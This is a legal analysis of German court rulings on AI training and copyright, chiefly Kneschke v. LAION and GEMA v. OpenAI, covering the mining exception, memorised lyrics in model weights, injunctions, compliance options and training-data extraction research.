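The Hamburg litigation over LAION concerned only copies made before any training. LAION, a non-profit association, compiled a dataset of links to images on the web, with a description of each. It downloaded the images so that software could check whether the descriptions matched them. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued over the copying of one of his images. The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim in September 2024. The Higher Regional Court (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, or OLG Hamburg) dismissed his appeal on 10 December 2025, a month after the Munich ruling, as it announced in *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025).

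The first court had relied only on the research exception in section 60d and thought the opt-out was probably valid, according to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*. The appeal court also relied on the general exception in section 44b, as CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig* explains. It could do so because it rejected the opt-out, which was written in ordinary language. ECIJA's *Germany* (2026) reads the decision as strengthening a European model in which rightholders must opt out in machine-readable form.

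The title of Bird & Bird's article is broader than the case, which concerned a dataset LAION built and did not involve a model. Stieper notes in *Die Verwendung von Bibliotheksbeständen für das Training generativer KI* that the appeal court expressly left open whether the exceptions cover AI training. The decision is therefore easy to reconcile with the Munich ruling. LAION's software needed Kneschke's photograph for one comparison, and LG München I also regards that kind of copying as permitted. Neither court has held that a developer may keep a photograph or a lyric in a model.

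The Hamburg decision is not final either. According to heise online's *AI Training*, the appeal court allowed a further appeal because no top court had yet ruled on copyright and AI training. Hogan Lovells' case summary, *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*, lists the case as pending at the BGH.

OpenAI also tried to use the research exception, which rightholders cannot opt out of. It argued that the exception depends on the type of organisation, not the purpose of the mining, and that its group qualified because the parent company was founded as a non-profit and had remained one (Rn. 75, 99). The court accepted that a research organisation may have commercial aims. But such an organisation must either reinvest all its profits in research or work in the public interest under a state-recognised mandate, and OpenAI had claimed neither (Rn. 213). LAION could rely on the exception because it was a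 non-commercial association whose purpose was AI research.

The section 60d defence would probably have failed even if OpenAI had qualified for it. That section uses the same definition of text and data mining as section 44b, and Stieper concludes that this definition does not cover storing works in a model's weights, whoever trained the model.

### GEMA's opt-out and the consent defence

In May 2022 GEMA's members changed their standard contract so that GEMA could opt out on their behalf, and in 2023 GEMA began requiring licensees who put music online to declare an opt-out as well. It published its own declaration on its website and has included it in the site's legal notice since 2024 (Rn. 7). In December 2023 it wrote to OpenAI's parent company to point out the declaration (Rn. 32).

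OpenAI replied that the notice came too late, that GEMA had no authority to give it, and that it was not machine-readable (Rn. 100). It argued that the proper method was robots.txt, a file that lists which pages of a website automated crawlers should leave alone. OpenAI said that it had respected these files, and that each of the nine lyrics came from a page that did not block the crawler of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages (Rn. 85–86). GEMA objected that robots.txt can block web addresses but not works (Rn. 56). Lyricists cannot edit the robots.txt files of other people's websites where their songs appear.

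Both sides had reasonable arguments about whether GEMA's opt-out was valid, and GEMA might well have lost on this issue under the Hamburg appeal court's approach. LG München I left the issue open because the text and data mining exception did not cover memorised lyrics, with or without an opt-out.

As a result, a lyricist can bring the same claim as GEMA without having opted out through robots.txt, and a developer can infringe even if it obeyed every such file. The ruling does little for authors whose texts the model was trained on but did not memorise. They need a valid opt-out and a claim over the preparatory copies, which falls under American law, including its fair use defence, if the developer made those copies in the United States. This is probably why GEMA sued over the weights, since it could win without challenging the preparatory copies.

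OpenAI also argued, along the lines of the thumbnail case, that rightholders who put the lyrics online had consented to their customary uses, which since 2018 had included developing language models (Rn. 109). The court noted that the parties disputed whether the rightholders had put the lyrics freely online at all, and that OpenAI had to prove they had (Rn. 218). In any case, it did not regard training as a use that rightholders had to expect, let alone the making of lasting copies, which OpenAI itself called a rare bug. The court added that if posting a text online amounted to consent, developers could ignore the limits of section 44b (Rn. 219).

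Förster cites a 2026 article by Apel and Kleinert, who doubt that the court's reasoning on consent readily applies to other cases. Some of that reasoning does depend on the facts of the case. GEMA said that hardly anyone knew about language models before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 (Rn. 47), and someone who posts a poem today can no longer say that. But the argument about section 44b applies whatever people know. The legislature gave authors a way to opt out of mining, and it would be odd if authors who didn't opt out were taken to permit more than the exception does. The court also rejected the defence of incidental inclusion, for the reason that Wyczik criticises.

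### Whether generative training is text and data mining at all

OpenAI argued that the exception covers training and everything that results from it. In its view, the legislature clearly wanted to permit training, so the exception must include all copies that arise in the process, or it would defeat its purpose of making new technologies possible (Rn. 99). This is persuasive for copies that training requires, such as those in working memory. It is less persuasive for the nine lyrics, since nobody has suggested that GPT-4 needed them to write German.

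Bonadio (2026) supports OpenAI's position in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, arguing that training is not reproduction as such, because it encodes statistical patterns and does not fix protected expression, and that even if training involved temporary copies, Article 4 would permit them. These arguments cover most of what happens in training, but not a lyric that users can still retrieve years later, since such a copy is hardly temporary.

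At the other extreme, Dornis and Stober (2024) argue in *Urheberrecht und Training generativer KI-Modelle* that the exception does not apply to generative training at all. Dornis is a law professor in Hanover and Stober a professor of artificial intelligence in Magdeburg. They wrote the study for the Initiative Urheberrecht, which represents about 140,000 authors and performers through its member organisations.

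Dornis and Stober base their argument on a distinction between semantics, the information a text conveys, and syntax, the way its author has put the words together. Copyright protects the syntax. Someone who searches Christmas songs for references to snow uses only their semantics. A language model learns which word follows which, so it uses the syntax as well. Dornis and Stober argue that the legislature designed the exception only for semantic analysis and did not foresee machines that write songs when it passed the DSM Directive in 2019. They also think that current models memorise their training data, although no one built a storage mechanism into them.

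Dornis and Stober also argue, as a fallback, that generative training fails the three-step test, because developers use everything authors have created to build products that compete with them. Under this test, EU law applies exceptions only in special cases, and only if they neither conflict with the normal exploitation of a work nor unreasonably harm the rightholder's legitimate interests. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) also uses the test to question whether the exception fits generative uses.

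If training itself is the infringing act, the Munich court's findings about memorisation become largely unnecessary. A company would infringe copyright whenever it trained on a protected text without a licence, whether or not the model could reproduce any of it.

Stieper, a law professor in Halle, gives the fullest reply. He too wrote for an interested party, since his article grew out of a legal opinion for the German Library Association, whose members would like to make their collections available for training. He says that most German scholars and the federal government apply the exception to training. His best argument against the distinction is that ordinary text mining routinely uses syntax. For example, literary scholars try to identify who wrote an anonymous text by comparing its sentence patterns with those of known authors. The statutory definition refers to patterns and correlations,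 and in text mining these will mostly concern syntax.

He also cites the EU's AI Act of 2024, which requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs under Article 4. That duty would serve little purpose if Article 4 did not apply to training. Dornis and Stober answer that the legislature showed no specific intention to settle the matter in the AI Act and never examined how generative training differs from mining. This may be true, but courts usually try to interpret two EU laws so that both make sense.

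Stieper also has the better historical argument, because the directive was meant to promote technology that did not yet exist. LG München I reasoned similarly when it applied a reproduction right from 2001 to the weights of GPT-4. Authors who welcome that step cannot easily object when a court applies an exception from 2019 to language models.

The three-step test is harder because Stieper disagrees with Dornis and Stober about what copyright is for, and better evidence about what models store would not settle that. Stieper says that any competition comes from a model's outputs, and that copyright already deals with outputs that contain recognisable parts of a work. If a songwriter loses commissions to generated songs that copy nobody, Stieper thinks copyright does not protect against that loss, while Dornis and Stober think the loss should count when the developer has used the songwriter's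 own work to build the competitor.

On memorised text, however, Stieper agrees with the Munich court that a work someone can retrieve from the weights is a separate copy, which is the result of mining rather than a means to it. He is more cautious than the court about when such a copy exists. He would say that the model does not embody a work if even an expert cannot find it there and it reappears only unpredictably in response to certain prompts.

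The more authoritative *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), delivered on 3 November 2026, advised the CJEU on whether Google's Gemini chatbot infringes press publishers' rights. The case is between Like Company, a Hungarian web portal operator, and Google. Szpunar considers training to involve reproductions, but finds that the three-step test does not call for a different reading of the exception. He sees no conflict with normal exploitation and no unreasonable prejudice to rightholders, which directly contradicts Dornis and Stober. Like the Munich court, he examines the trained model separately from the training.

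Advocate General Szpunar discusses all this only in case the CJEU wants to consider it. According to the court's summary, *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026), he mainly advises it to declare the questions about training inadmissible, because there is no evidence that Google trained its models on Like Company's articles and because training is not an online use of press publications. Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) had also urged caution in *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*.

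GEMA asked LG München I to refer the case to the CJEU (Rn. 119). The court refused, partly because it had no doubts about the law and partly because it expected the CJEU to deal with AI training in Like Company's case (Rn. 311–312). If the CJEU follows its Advocate General, it will not deal with training in that case, and another court will have to refer the question.

### What follows if memorisation cannot be prevented

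The Munich court wrote that the mining exception does not cover training on copyrighted works if the state of the art does not allow developers to prevent memorisation (Rn. 209). The court's distinction between mining and memorisation seems to leave developers free to train on protected works as long as the model does not memorise them, but this sentence makes that less certain.

Under Rn. 209, each side's account of the technology helps the other side's case. OpenAI told the court that it cannot completely prevent its models from generating training data (Rn. 84), and the parties agreed that research has found no complete solution (Rn. 25). OpenAI said this to show that it was doing its best, but under Rn. 209 it supports the argument that the training was unlawful. GEMA said that OpenAI could train a model on data from which it had effectively removed the duplicates (Rn. 70). If that would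 prevent memorisation, the exception could still cover the training.

The sentence can be read in two ways. On the narrow reading, it means only that a developer cannot excuse a memorised lyric by saying that memorisation was unavoidable. On the broad reading, unavoidable memorisation takes all of training outside the exception, including the copies made to prepare for it. Suppose a developer trains a model on a million protected texts and the model memorises 1 per cent of them, GEMA's minimum figure. The developer has infringed copyright in 10,000 texts on the narrow reading and in all one million on the broad reading.

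The wording favours the broad reading, since the court wrote that the exception does not cover "training" and did not limit this to the memorised copies. Another argument for it starts from the court's view that the exception permits preparatory copies because mining does not harm authors' interests (Rn. 195). If training always leaves some works in the model, that assumption no longer holds for training as a whole.

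The rest of the judgment fits the narrow reading better. The court had just held that the exception covers copies made to prepare training data (Rn. 196), and it judged each copy by its purpose. A company that downloads a song to analyse it has the same purpose whether or not the model later memorises the song. When discussing the security GEMA had to provide before enforcing the judgment, the court also said that OpenAI could reasonably be expected to train a new model, which by OpenAI's account takes six months (Rn. 315). The court would have been unlikely to say this so simply if it thought it had just prohibited training on most of the internet.

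Scholars already disagreed on this point before the ruling. According to Stieper, Hofmann argued in 2024 that memorisation takes the earlier copies outside the exception too. Stieper rejects this and cites the Hamburg appeal court in support. If he reads that decision correctly, a higher German court has already taken a position against the broad reading of Rn. 209, though the case did not involve a model.

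The Munich court did not need the sentence to decide the case, because GEMA had not sued over the preparatory copies. The court also made no finding on whether developers can prevent memorisation. Legally, the ruling covers nine lyrics in two models. In the court's view, the exception applies to training in principle, but not to the copies that remain in the model (Rn. 193). Some summaries describe a broader ruling. An editorial headnote to the published judgment says that the exception does not cover copies made when training the model, and Meese similarly writes that it does not apply to the process of training.

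The difference between a ruling on memorisation and one on training is smaller in practice, because a developer cannot know in advance exactly which texts a model will memorise. It finds out whether it has infringed only after paying for the training. Licensing everything would be safe, but Förster considers it impossible. He asks whether the ruling therefore effectively bans language models, and sees a conflict with the AI Act, which assumes that companies may train them.

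On the narrow reading, "ban" is too strong a word. Developers know that famous songs carry a particular risk, and they can remove duplicates of the lyrics, leave such songs out or buy a licence from GEMA. These measures would miss some lyrics, and the developer would remain liable for those. Some lawyers would prefer a new exception that permits such training and requires payment to the authors. The court said that this is a proposal and not the law (Rn. 209).

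## What the ruling on the weights adds to the ruling on outputs

LG München I ruled separately on the model's weights and the chatbot's answers, and issued an injunction for each. GEMA could therefore have won the injunction over the answers even if the court had accepted OpenAI's view that a model contains no copies. If the answers were the only infringement, a developer that could not find every memorised lyric before releasing a model could still avoid infringing by stopping the chatbot from displaying the lyrics.

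### How the answers infringed

Many of the answers mixed real lines with invented ones, so the court first had to decide whether the lyrics were still recognisable. It asked whether creative elements of the original reappeared in the answer, even if the two texts made a different overall impression (Rn. 243). Invented lines therefore made no difference if the answer still contained a protected passage. For "Über den Wolken", the chatbot produced the first verse and the chorus, about 75 words, along with invented text. For "Es schneit", it made up the verses but gave the 34-word chorus three times, changing only the punctuation and the spelling of one word (Rn. 251–256).

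The 15 words from "Männer" are the easiest to challenge. The court found them original because of their parallel structure and the contrast between outward strength and inner fragility (Rn. 249). An appeal court could disagree, but that would affect only this song.

OpenAI also argued that the chatbot had generated the texts independently. Copyright does not stop two authors from independently writing the same text, which German lawyers call a double creation. The court rejected this defence because OpenAI had trained the models on the lyrics and the models had memorised them (Rn. 236–238). The training alone, which both sides accepted, would probably have been enough, since a company that has used a text can hardly claim to have arrived at it independently. A higher court could therefore hold that memorised lyrics are not a copyright reproduction and still uphold the ruling on outputs.

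The answers infringed two rights. When a user's device displays a lyric, its working memory holds a copy, and for registered users OpenAI's servers store another in the chat history (Rn. 10, 274). The court treated both copies as reproductions. The first soon disappears, but the user can reopen the stored chat months later.

The court also held that OpenAI had made the lyrics available to the public. Anyone with an internet connection could use ChatGPT, even without registering, and it was enough that they could retrieve a lyric, whether or not anyone had asked for one (Rn. 261, 268). OpenAI objected that its answers vary, so the text it allegedly makes available is not the text the user receives. The court replied that variations make no difference if the lyric remains recognisable (Rn. 262). OpenAI also argued that the lyrics were already freely available online. The court rejected this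 because someone who copies a text from one website to another without permission reaches a new public, and it thought this applied all the more to a language model (Rn. 270).

The ruling on outputs already covers much of what a rightholder would want from a ruling on the weights. As long as a chatbot is online and unfiltered, any memorised lyric that users can easily retrieve is being made available, which infringes copyright even if nobody retrieves it.

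### When the user might be responsible

OpenAI argued that users make the copies, since the chatbot generates nothing until someone enters a prompt (Rn. 106). Under a test that German courts borrow from criminal law, the person who controls the act of reproduction is the one who makes the copy (Rn. 276–277). The court held that OpenAI had that control, because its models had determined the content of the answers and GEMA's lawyers had only triggered the process.

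The court contrasted ChatGPT with internet radio recorders (Rn. 278). A user of such a service chooses a broadcast for it to record, and German law regards the user as the maker of the recording. The service supplies the equipment and the broadcast comes from a radio station, whereas OpenAI supplied both the equipment and the lyrics.

In deciding whether OpenAI had made the lyrics available to the public, the court applied EU law, which distinguishes companies that give access to a work themselves from intermediaries. A video platform that only hosts other people's uploads is liable only if it meets further conditions, such as playing a central role and acting deliberately. The court held that OpenAI had acted directly, and added that OpenAI would have met the stricter conditions too, because it had known about memorisation since at least 2021 (Rn. 264–265).

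Control over the copying could pass to a user who provokes an output (Rn. 277). The court did not define provocation, but OpenAI's riddle is a clear example because its clues determined every word. Someone who pastes in a complete lyric and asks the chatbot to correct the spelling would presumably also be responsible. If the user pastes in the first verse and asks for the second, the operator would still seem to be responsible under the court's reasoning, because the model supplies the new words.

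Responsibility is less clear when a user gets round a filter with an elaborate prompt that contains none of the lyric. The words come from the model, but the user has worked hard to obtain something the operator tried to withhold. The court relied on GEMA's prompts being simple and on their supplying no content (Rn. 263). Here those two considerations conflict, and the court did not say which matters more.

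### Why the defences failed

OpenAI invoked the exceptions for quotation, pastiche and private copying. A quotation must serve a purpose such as illustrating a statement or defending an opinion. The court held that a language model cannot engage with a work in this way (Rn. 285). That holding is broader than the case required. A user could ask for two lines of "Bochum" to discuss them in an essay, but GEMA's lawyers had asked for the lyrics themselves, and the answers contained no discussion of them.

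The court rejected the pastiche defence, which permits certain artistic borrowings from existing works, because a model has no personality to express and the prompts had no artistic content (Rn. 287). The CJEU has since ruled on pastiche in the dispute over the Kraftwerk sample. According to IP Helpdesk's *CJEU Grand Chamber rules on music sampling and pastiche* (2026), musicians should ask whether the new piece establishes "an identifiable creative dialogue with the original". That test concerns the piece rather than its maker's personality, so a parody of "Junge" that a user develops with a chatbot might pass it, but a chatbot's simple recitation of the song would not.

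The private-copy exception protects only natural persons, and both defendants are companies (Rn. 289). This is why it mattered who had made the copies. If users had made them, many could have said they copied a lyric for private use, and GEMA might have had no claim over those copies against anyone.

The ruling on the weights could also weaken a user's private copying defence, although the court did not discuss this. Section 53 of the German Act does not permit private copies from an obviously unlawful source. If the weights contain an infringing copy, the user is copying from an unlawful source. Few users could be expected to know that the weights infringe, so the source is probably not "obviously" unlawful, but a user who had read about this judgment would have a weaker argument.

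### If the answers were the only infringement

The table compares the acts the court distinguished. The court ruled only on OpenAI's models and answers, though it also commented on preparatory copies. The entries about users and other companies are inferences.

| | Preparing the data | Lyrics in the weights | Lyrics in the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the act occurs | When someone collects and converts the texts | During training, and again when someone copies the model | Once users can retrieve the lyric; further copies arise with each answer |
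| Where it occurs | Where the developer collects and stores the texts | Where the developer trains the model, and where others copy it | Where users have access, on their devices and on the servers that store chats |
| Who commits it | The developer or whoever compiles the dataset | The developer, the operator and perhaps anyone who downloads the model | The operator, or possibly a user who provokes the answer |
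| Which exceptions may apply | Text and data mining, unless the rightholder has opted out | None for OpenAI; perhaps private copying for an individual | None for OpenAI; perhaps private copying, quotation or pastiche for a user |
| What would end it | Deleting the files | A licence, removing the lyric from the model or deleting the model | A licence, an effective filter or withdrawing the service |

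If the outputs alone infringed copyright, OpenAI could keep its models and concentrate on controlling what ChatGPT displays. It could test a new model internally without worrying about what the model had memorised. A company that published the weights might still be liable for helping others to obtain the lyrics, but someone who downloaded the weights and never asked the model for a song would not have infringed. The legal scholars cited by Haviv and colleagues want roughly this result.

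The ruling on the weights would probably change damages too. German law lets a rightholder claim the fee that the infringer would have paid for a licence. GEMA's agreements with the lyricists list training and output as separate uses (Rn. 148), so GEMA could try to claim a fee for both. Without the ruling on the weights, it would have to calculate damages from the text that ChatGPT displayed or made accessible.

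Rightholders would still need claims over outputs even if every court accepted the Munich view of the weights. A chatbot can search the web and display an article that its model has never memorised, and no change to the weights would prevent this. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* reports the Advocate General's view in Like Company's case that such real-time reuse may infringe press publishers' rights.

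### A perfect filter on a German server

Suppose that OpenAI keeps one of the disputed models on a server in Frankfurt and installs a filter that blocks every answer containing a recognisable passage from any of the nine lyrics. The filter leaves the model's weights unchanged.

The filter would stop new infringements through the answers, because no lyric would reach a user's device or enter the chat history, and the public could no longer retrieve the lyrics. OpenAI would still have to delete lyrics from chats stored before it installed the filter. If the filter checks finished answers, the model would still generate the lyric on the server before the filter blocked it. The reproduction right can extend to such short-lived copies (Rn. 179), although the exception for temporary copies might permit them. The court did not consider this.

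An output filter would not change the information in the weights, and an OpenAI engineer could still run the model without the filter and ask for "Atemlos". Under the court's remarks on works that are hard to perceive (Rn. 189), the filtered model would therefore still infringe.

That conclusion is an inference. The court considered only models from which people could retrieve the lyrics with simple prompts, so it did not need those remarks to decide the case. A judge who followed Lemley and Cooper might decide the Frankfurt case differently, because users could no longer extract the text.

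There is also a gap in the court's reasoning about where and when OpenAI made the copy. Section 16 gives authors the right to make copies, and leaving an existing copy on a server does not make a new one. The court assigned the copying to the training phase (Rn. 167) but did not say where training took place. OpenAI provides the models partly from Germany (Rn. 4), so the relevant act there is probably transferring the trained weights to a German server. An operator also makes a copy whenever it loads the weights from storage into processor memory to run the model, so the gap may have little practical effect while the model is in use.

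The location of the server matters more. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* describes the order as forbidding OpenAI to store the lyrics on any infrastructure in Germany. The order doesn't mention servers or storage, but the description of its reach is reasonable because GEMA sought protection only for Germany (Rn. 157). If OpenAI moved the model from Frankfurt to Dublin, the injunction on the weights would probably no longer apply. GEMA could then try to sue under Irish law, which implements the same directive. The injunction on outputs would apply wherever the server was, because users in Germany could still receive the lyrics.

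OpenAI might thus satisfy both injunctions without changing the model, by using a perfect filter and running the model on servers outside Germany. The court did not discuss this possibility. If this works, the ruling on the weights would have less effect on a company that can choose where to run its models, and the most effect on companies and universities that need to run theirs in Germany.

An injunction against a model that never displays their songs guards the lyricists against the risk that the filter may fail, or that someone may steal the weights or run them without the filter. It also strengthens GEMA's position in licence negotiations. But the harm to a lyricist is much smaller than when ChatGPT outputs the lyrics, and the court's reasons for protecting authors concern their interest in exploiting their works (Rn. 208). OpenAI would therefore have a better argument about proportionality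 in the Frankfurt case than it had in Munich.

### Downloading an open-weight model

OpenAI did not publish the weights of GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so the court had no reason to discuss downloading them. Suppose another developer publishes the weights of a model that has memorised "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei", and a company in Cologne downloads them to summarise invoices. No one at the company ever prompts the model for song lyrics.

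If the weights contain a reproduction of the lyric, downloading the model creates another one on the company's computer, as Lemley and Cooper also conclude for American law. The German company could not plead fair use. The private-copy exception does not cover companies, and the mining exception would not apply, because the company uses the model to process invoices and does not analyse the song. If only outputs infringed, downloading the model would not make the company liable.

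GEMA could seek an injunction without showing fault, but it could claim damages only if the company had acted intentionally or negligently. German courts expect anyone who uses protected works to check that they have permission (Rn. 232). It is unclear what the Cologne company should have checked, because it may not know the training data and cannot discover an unknown set of memorised texts by asking the model for songs one at a time. The case against OpenAI was much easier, because OpenAI had trained the models itself and researchers had warned it about memorisation.

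An individual who downloads the model for a hobby is in a better position, because the private-copy exception may apply. A university studying memorisation could argue that it copies the model to analyse the texts inside it, which is closer to text and data mining than anything OpenAI did with the finished weights. Neither argument has been tested in this case, and both depend partly on whether the copy came from a lawful source.

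Publishing the weights carries more risk than downloading them, because a developer that puts a model online makes copies and lets the public obtain the memorised lyrics. The Munich court has since gone further and ordered the music service Suno to stop offering its model in Germany, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case*. A website that only hosts models uploaded by others could argue that it is an intermediary, like a video platform, but its argument would be weaker if GEMA had told it which model contained which lyric and it had done nothing.

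Many companies fine-tune a published model, meaning they train it further on their own data. The law firm Peterka & Partners warns that these companies inherit the base model's potential liability and should investigate where the model came from. "Inherit" is slightly misleading, because a company that copies the base model onto its own servers would be liable for its own copy. The advice to investigate is sound, but a company can rarely do more than ask the original developer for assurances, test the model for well-known texts and negotiate an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the company's losses if a rightholder sues.

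Companies that only use ChatGPT do not hold the weights, so the first injunction hardly affects them. But Härting warns that rightholders could also bring claims against businesses that use AI systems. Such a claim is most plausible when the business reuses the answer. For example, a radio station that asks ChatGPT for the lyrics of "Männer" and publishes them on its website is itself making the text available, regardless of who was responsible for ChatGPT's answer.

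### What the court ordered

The first injunction covers the lyrics in the models, and the second covers those in the chatbot's answers. Only the second expressly mentions reworked versions. Both refer to the infringements the court found, but German injunctions also cover later acts that are essentially the same. The order could therefore apply to a newer model that has memorised "Atemlos", although GEMA would have to prove the memorisation.

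OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany before the hearing, but the court still granted the injunctions. Once a company has infringed copyright, German courts presume that it may do so again unless it signs an undertaking to pay a penalty for any repetition, and OpenAI had not signed one (Rn. 221).

GEMA needs OpenAI to disclose its revenue so that it can calculate the damages the court awarded in principle (Rn. 293–294). It may be difficult to determine how much of that revenue to attribute to the lyrics, because subscribers pay for everything ChatGPT does and probably few subscribed to read lyrics. The ruling on the weights gives GEMA an argument for counting more of the revenue, because the model uses the same weights to answer questions about other subjects, such as tax or cooking. OpenAI could reply that the lyrics contribute practically nothing to those answers.

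If the judgment becomes final, GEMA may also publish the operative part in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* at OpenAI's expense. The court thought the public should learn of the ruling because it concerns every author whose works developers have used for training (Rn. 296).

GEMA can enforce the injunctions before the appeal is decided if it first provides security of €200,000 for each. If OpenAI wins the appeal, the money protects it against losses suffered in the meantime. OpenAI had asked for a much higher amount that reflected 18 months of lost profits, on the assumption that it would have to switch off its models until the appeal hearing (Rn. 314).

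The court reduced that period to six months, the time OpenAI said it needed to train a new model. It then refused to base the security on lost profits, because OpenAI had offered only a flat percentage of its gross margin on subscriptions, without evidence or a clear account of the costs it would save (Rn. 315). The security is low mainly because OpenAI did not document its losses, so it is a poor measure of what an injunction might cost the company.

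### OpenAI's warning that it might leave Germany

OpenAI warned that its withdrawal from Germany would have serious consequences for education, research and the economy (Rn. 112). This makes most sense as a warning about the injunction on the weights, since a company can block nine songs in a chatbot's answers without closing the service.

The court left open whether a defendant can rely on proportionality against a copyright injunction (Rn. 227). German patent law expressly allows this in exceptional cases. The Copyright Act mentions proportionality for the destruction and recall of copies but not for injunctions. In any event, the court held that OpenAI had not shown exceptional hardship, since every injunction burdens the defendant and the interests of third parties count only indirectly (Rn. 228).

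The court added that other companies offer language models, so an injunction against OpenAI would not deprive the public of the technology. This is one of the weaker parts of the judgment. The court referred to models that do not infringe or that operate under licences, without naming any. If other developers' models have memorised the same famous songs, GEMA could obtain similar injunctions against them.

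The court also said that OpenAI could buy a licence, but the judgment gives no price. OpenAI had complained that GEMA was using the lawsuit to impose an unreasonable licensing scheme. The court answered that the scheme covered musical works, not these lyrics, and that GEMA had not offered OpenAI any particular licence for the lyrics (Rn. 224). OpenAI had some protection against an excessive demand because, as it pointed out, a collecting society must grant licences on reasonable terms (Rn. 111).

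OpenAI asked for a grace period of at least six months to adapt its models (Rn. 113). The court refused because the company had known about the alleged infringements since GEMA's warning letter. By its own estimate, OpenAI could have trained a new model twice in the year since then (Rn. 229).

The refusal is harsh, because OpenAI had a serious legal defence and no court had yet rejected it. But under German law, companies generally bear the risk that their legal opinion is wrong. The order is also narrow, which helps the court's argument. OpenAI needed a model without nine lyrics, rather than one that memorises nothing. It could identify those lyrics by title, search for them in the training data and remove them. Some copies would contain spelling mistakes or appear inside longer articles, but finding them is far easier than finding every protected text on the internet.

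### Why OpenAI was negligent

Section 100 of the German Copyright Act lets infringers pay compensation instead of obeying an injunction, but only if they acted without intent or negligence and compliance would cause disproportionate damage. OpenAI tried to use this rule, but the court found that OpenAI had been negligent (Rn. 231–232).

The evidence was a 2021 study of GPT-2 by Carlini and colleagues, who extracted more than 600 passages that matched the training data exactly. One of the researchers worked for OpenAI, and the company helped confirm the matches. Researchers later extracted text from GPT-3.5 Turbo too and informed OpenAI before publishing. OpenAI therefore knew that its models could memorise training data, even if it did not know which songs GPT-4 would memorise.

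OpenAI could also point to unsettled law. The court agreed that no top court had ruled on the matter and that scholars had not reached a prevailing view (Rn. 233). But under German law, a mistake about the law excuses a company only if it had no reason to expect that a court would disagree, and OpenAI did not claim to have taken legal advice.

The finding matters for damages as well as for section 100. It is less convincing for the weights than for the outputs. A company that knows its chatbot may recite songs can easily foresee a copyright claim. It was harder to foresee in 2021 that a court would treat the weights as a separate copy, although some German scholars had already suggested it. Since the judgment, developers can no longer say they had no warning of this risk.

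### Filters, unlearning, retraining and licences

Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, published soon after the judgment, recommends complying through filters, licences, retraining and internal rules on outputs. The filters and internal rules would help OpenAI obey the second injunction, but if Rn. 189 is right, they would not satisfy the first, which requires OpenAI to change the model, move it or get legal permission to use the lyrics.

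MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI: AI Memorisation Reconsidered* is more optimistic about changing the model. It argues that, even on the Munich court's reasoning, a model would not contain reproductions if its developers had designed it to be unable to reproduce protected works and had verified that it could not. It discusses removing duplicates from the training data, changing how training works, and unlearning (adjusting a trained model to remove the influence of a particular text).

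One change to training is to leave some tokens out of the calculation that adjusts the weights. The model still reads them, but the software does not train it to predict them. Suppose a passage has 36 tokens and the software leaves out every fourth one. If the model gives the other 27 correct tokens a probability of 99 per cent each, and guesses each omitted token correctly one time in three, its chance of producing the whole passage is

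0.99²⁷ × (1/3)⁹ ≈ 0.00004

or about one in 26,000. Ordinary training that gave all 36 tokens a probability of 99 per cent would make the chance about 70 per cent. The software has to leave out the same tokens in every duplicate of the text. Otherwise the model could learn a missing token from another copy.

On these illustrative figures, a model that returns to the correct lyrics after each wrong guess would still get about 30 of the 36 tokens right. A researcher looking for exact copies would count this as a success for the technique, but a court asking whether the lyric is recognisable might still find infringement. MediaLaws cautions that current methods may not eliminate memorisation and that near-exact outputs can still be legally relevant.

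Unlearning would be more convenient, because the developer could keep its existing model. Unlike OpenAI, MediaLaws says this may be possible, citing research suggesting that developers can remove targeted material while preserving a model's general performance. Even if that works for "Junge", the developer has to show that the lyric is gone, not just harder to retrieve. If the model refuses to answer GEMA's simple prompts, GEMA can no longer obtain the proof it used, but the model may still have memorised the lyric.

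Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI: Memory is fragile, garbage lasts forever* concludes that developers must now show that their models are only abstract representations of human knowledge. This overstates developers' legal burden of proof. GEMA had to prove that the lyrics were in the models, and it would have to prove a breach before a court could fine OpenAI. The conclusion is more persuasive as practical advice, because a developer that tests its models for famous songs and keeps the results will find it easier to answer a claim or show that it took care.

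Retraining without the nine lyrics is the most reliable technical way to comply with this order, but the new model may memorise other songs, and another rightholder can then bring the same kind of case. The developer would also have to retrain every model it wants to keep running in Germany, including older ones that some business customers still use.

A licence is the only measure that works even if the lyrics stay in the weights and the chatbot displays them. Härting sees very good arguments that developers will need licences from societies such as GEMA when they cannot rule out memorisation. Licensing song lyrics is realistic because GEMA represents many authors and can license a large repertoire at once. Developers would need other agreements for novels, newspaper articles and poems, and they could not buy a licence from an author nobody can identify.

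## What extraction experiments show about memorised text

On the Munich court's view, a developer may need a licence for a lyric that its model has memorised, even if its chatbot never displays it. Researchers have been developing tests for memorisation since before ChatGPT existed, mostly using books and web pages. None of the studies discussed here was designed to measure memorisation of song lyrics, and their results for OpenAI concern GPT-2, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1, not the two models in the lawsuit. They cannot settle whether GPT-4 has memorised "Bochum", but they show how much a matching passage proves and how unevenly a model can memorise a single text.

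### The studies from 2021 and 2023

In the 2021 study that the court used as evidence of negligence, Carlini and colleagues had GPT-2 generate text and then searched the web by hand for matches. They confirmed only about 600 passages, or about 0.00001 per cent of the training data, mainly because checking by hand was slow.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, automated the check for memorised text. They had nine models with public training data generate a billion tokens each, then searched the training data for identical runs of at least 50 tokens. They chose that length by checking for overlaps with news articles newer than the largest training dataset. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that length to be safe. Between 0.2 and 1.4 per cent of the models'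 output was memorised, and each model yielded between 365,000 and 2.9 million different memorised passages.

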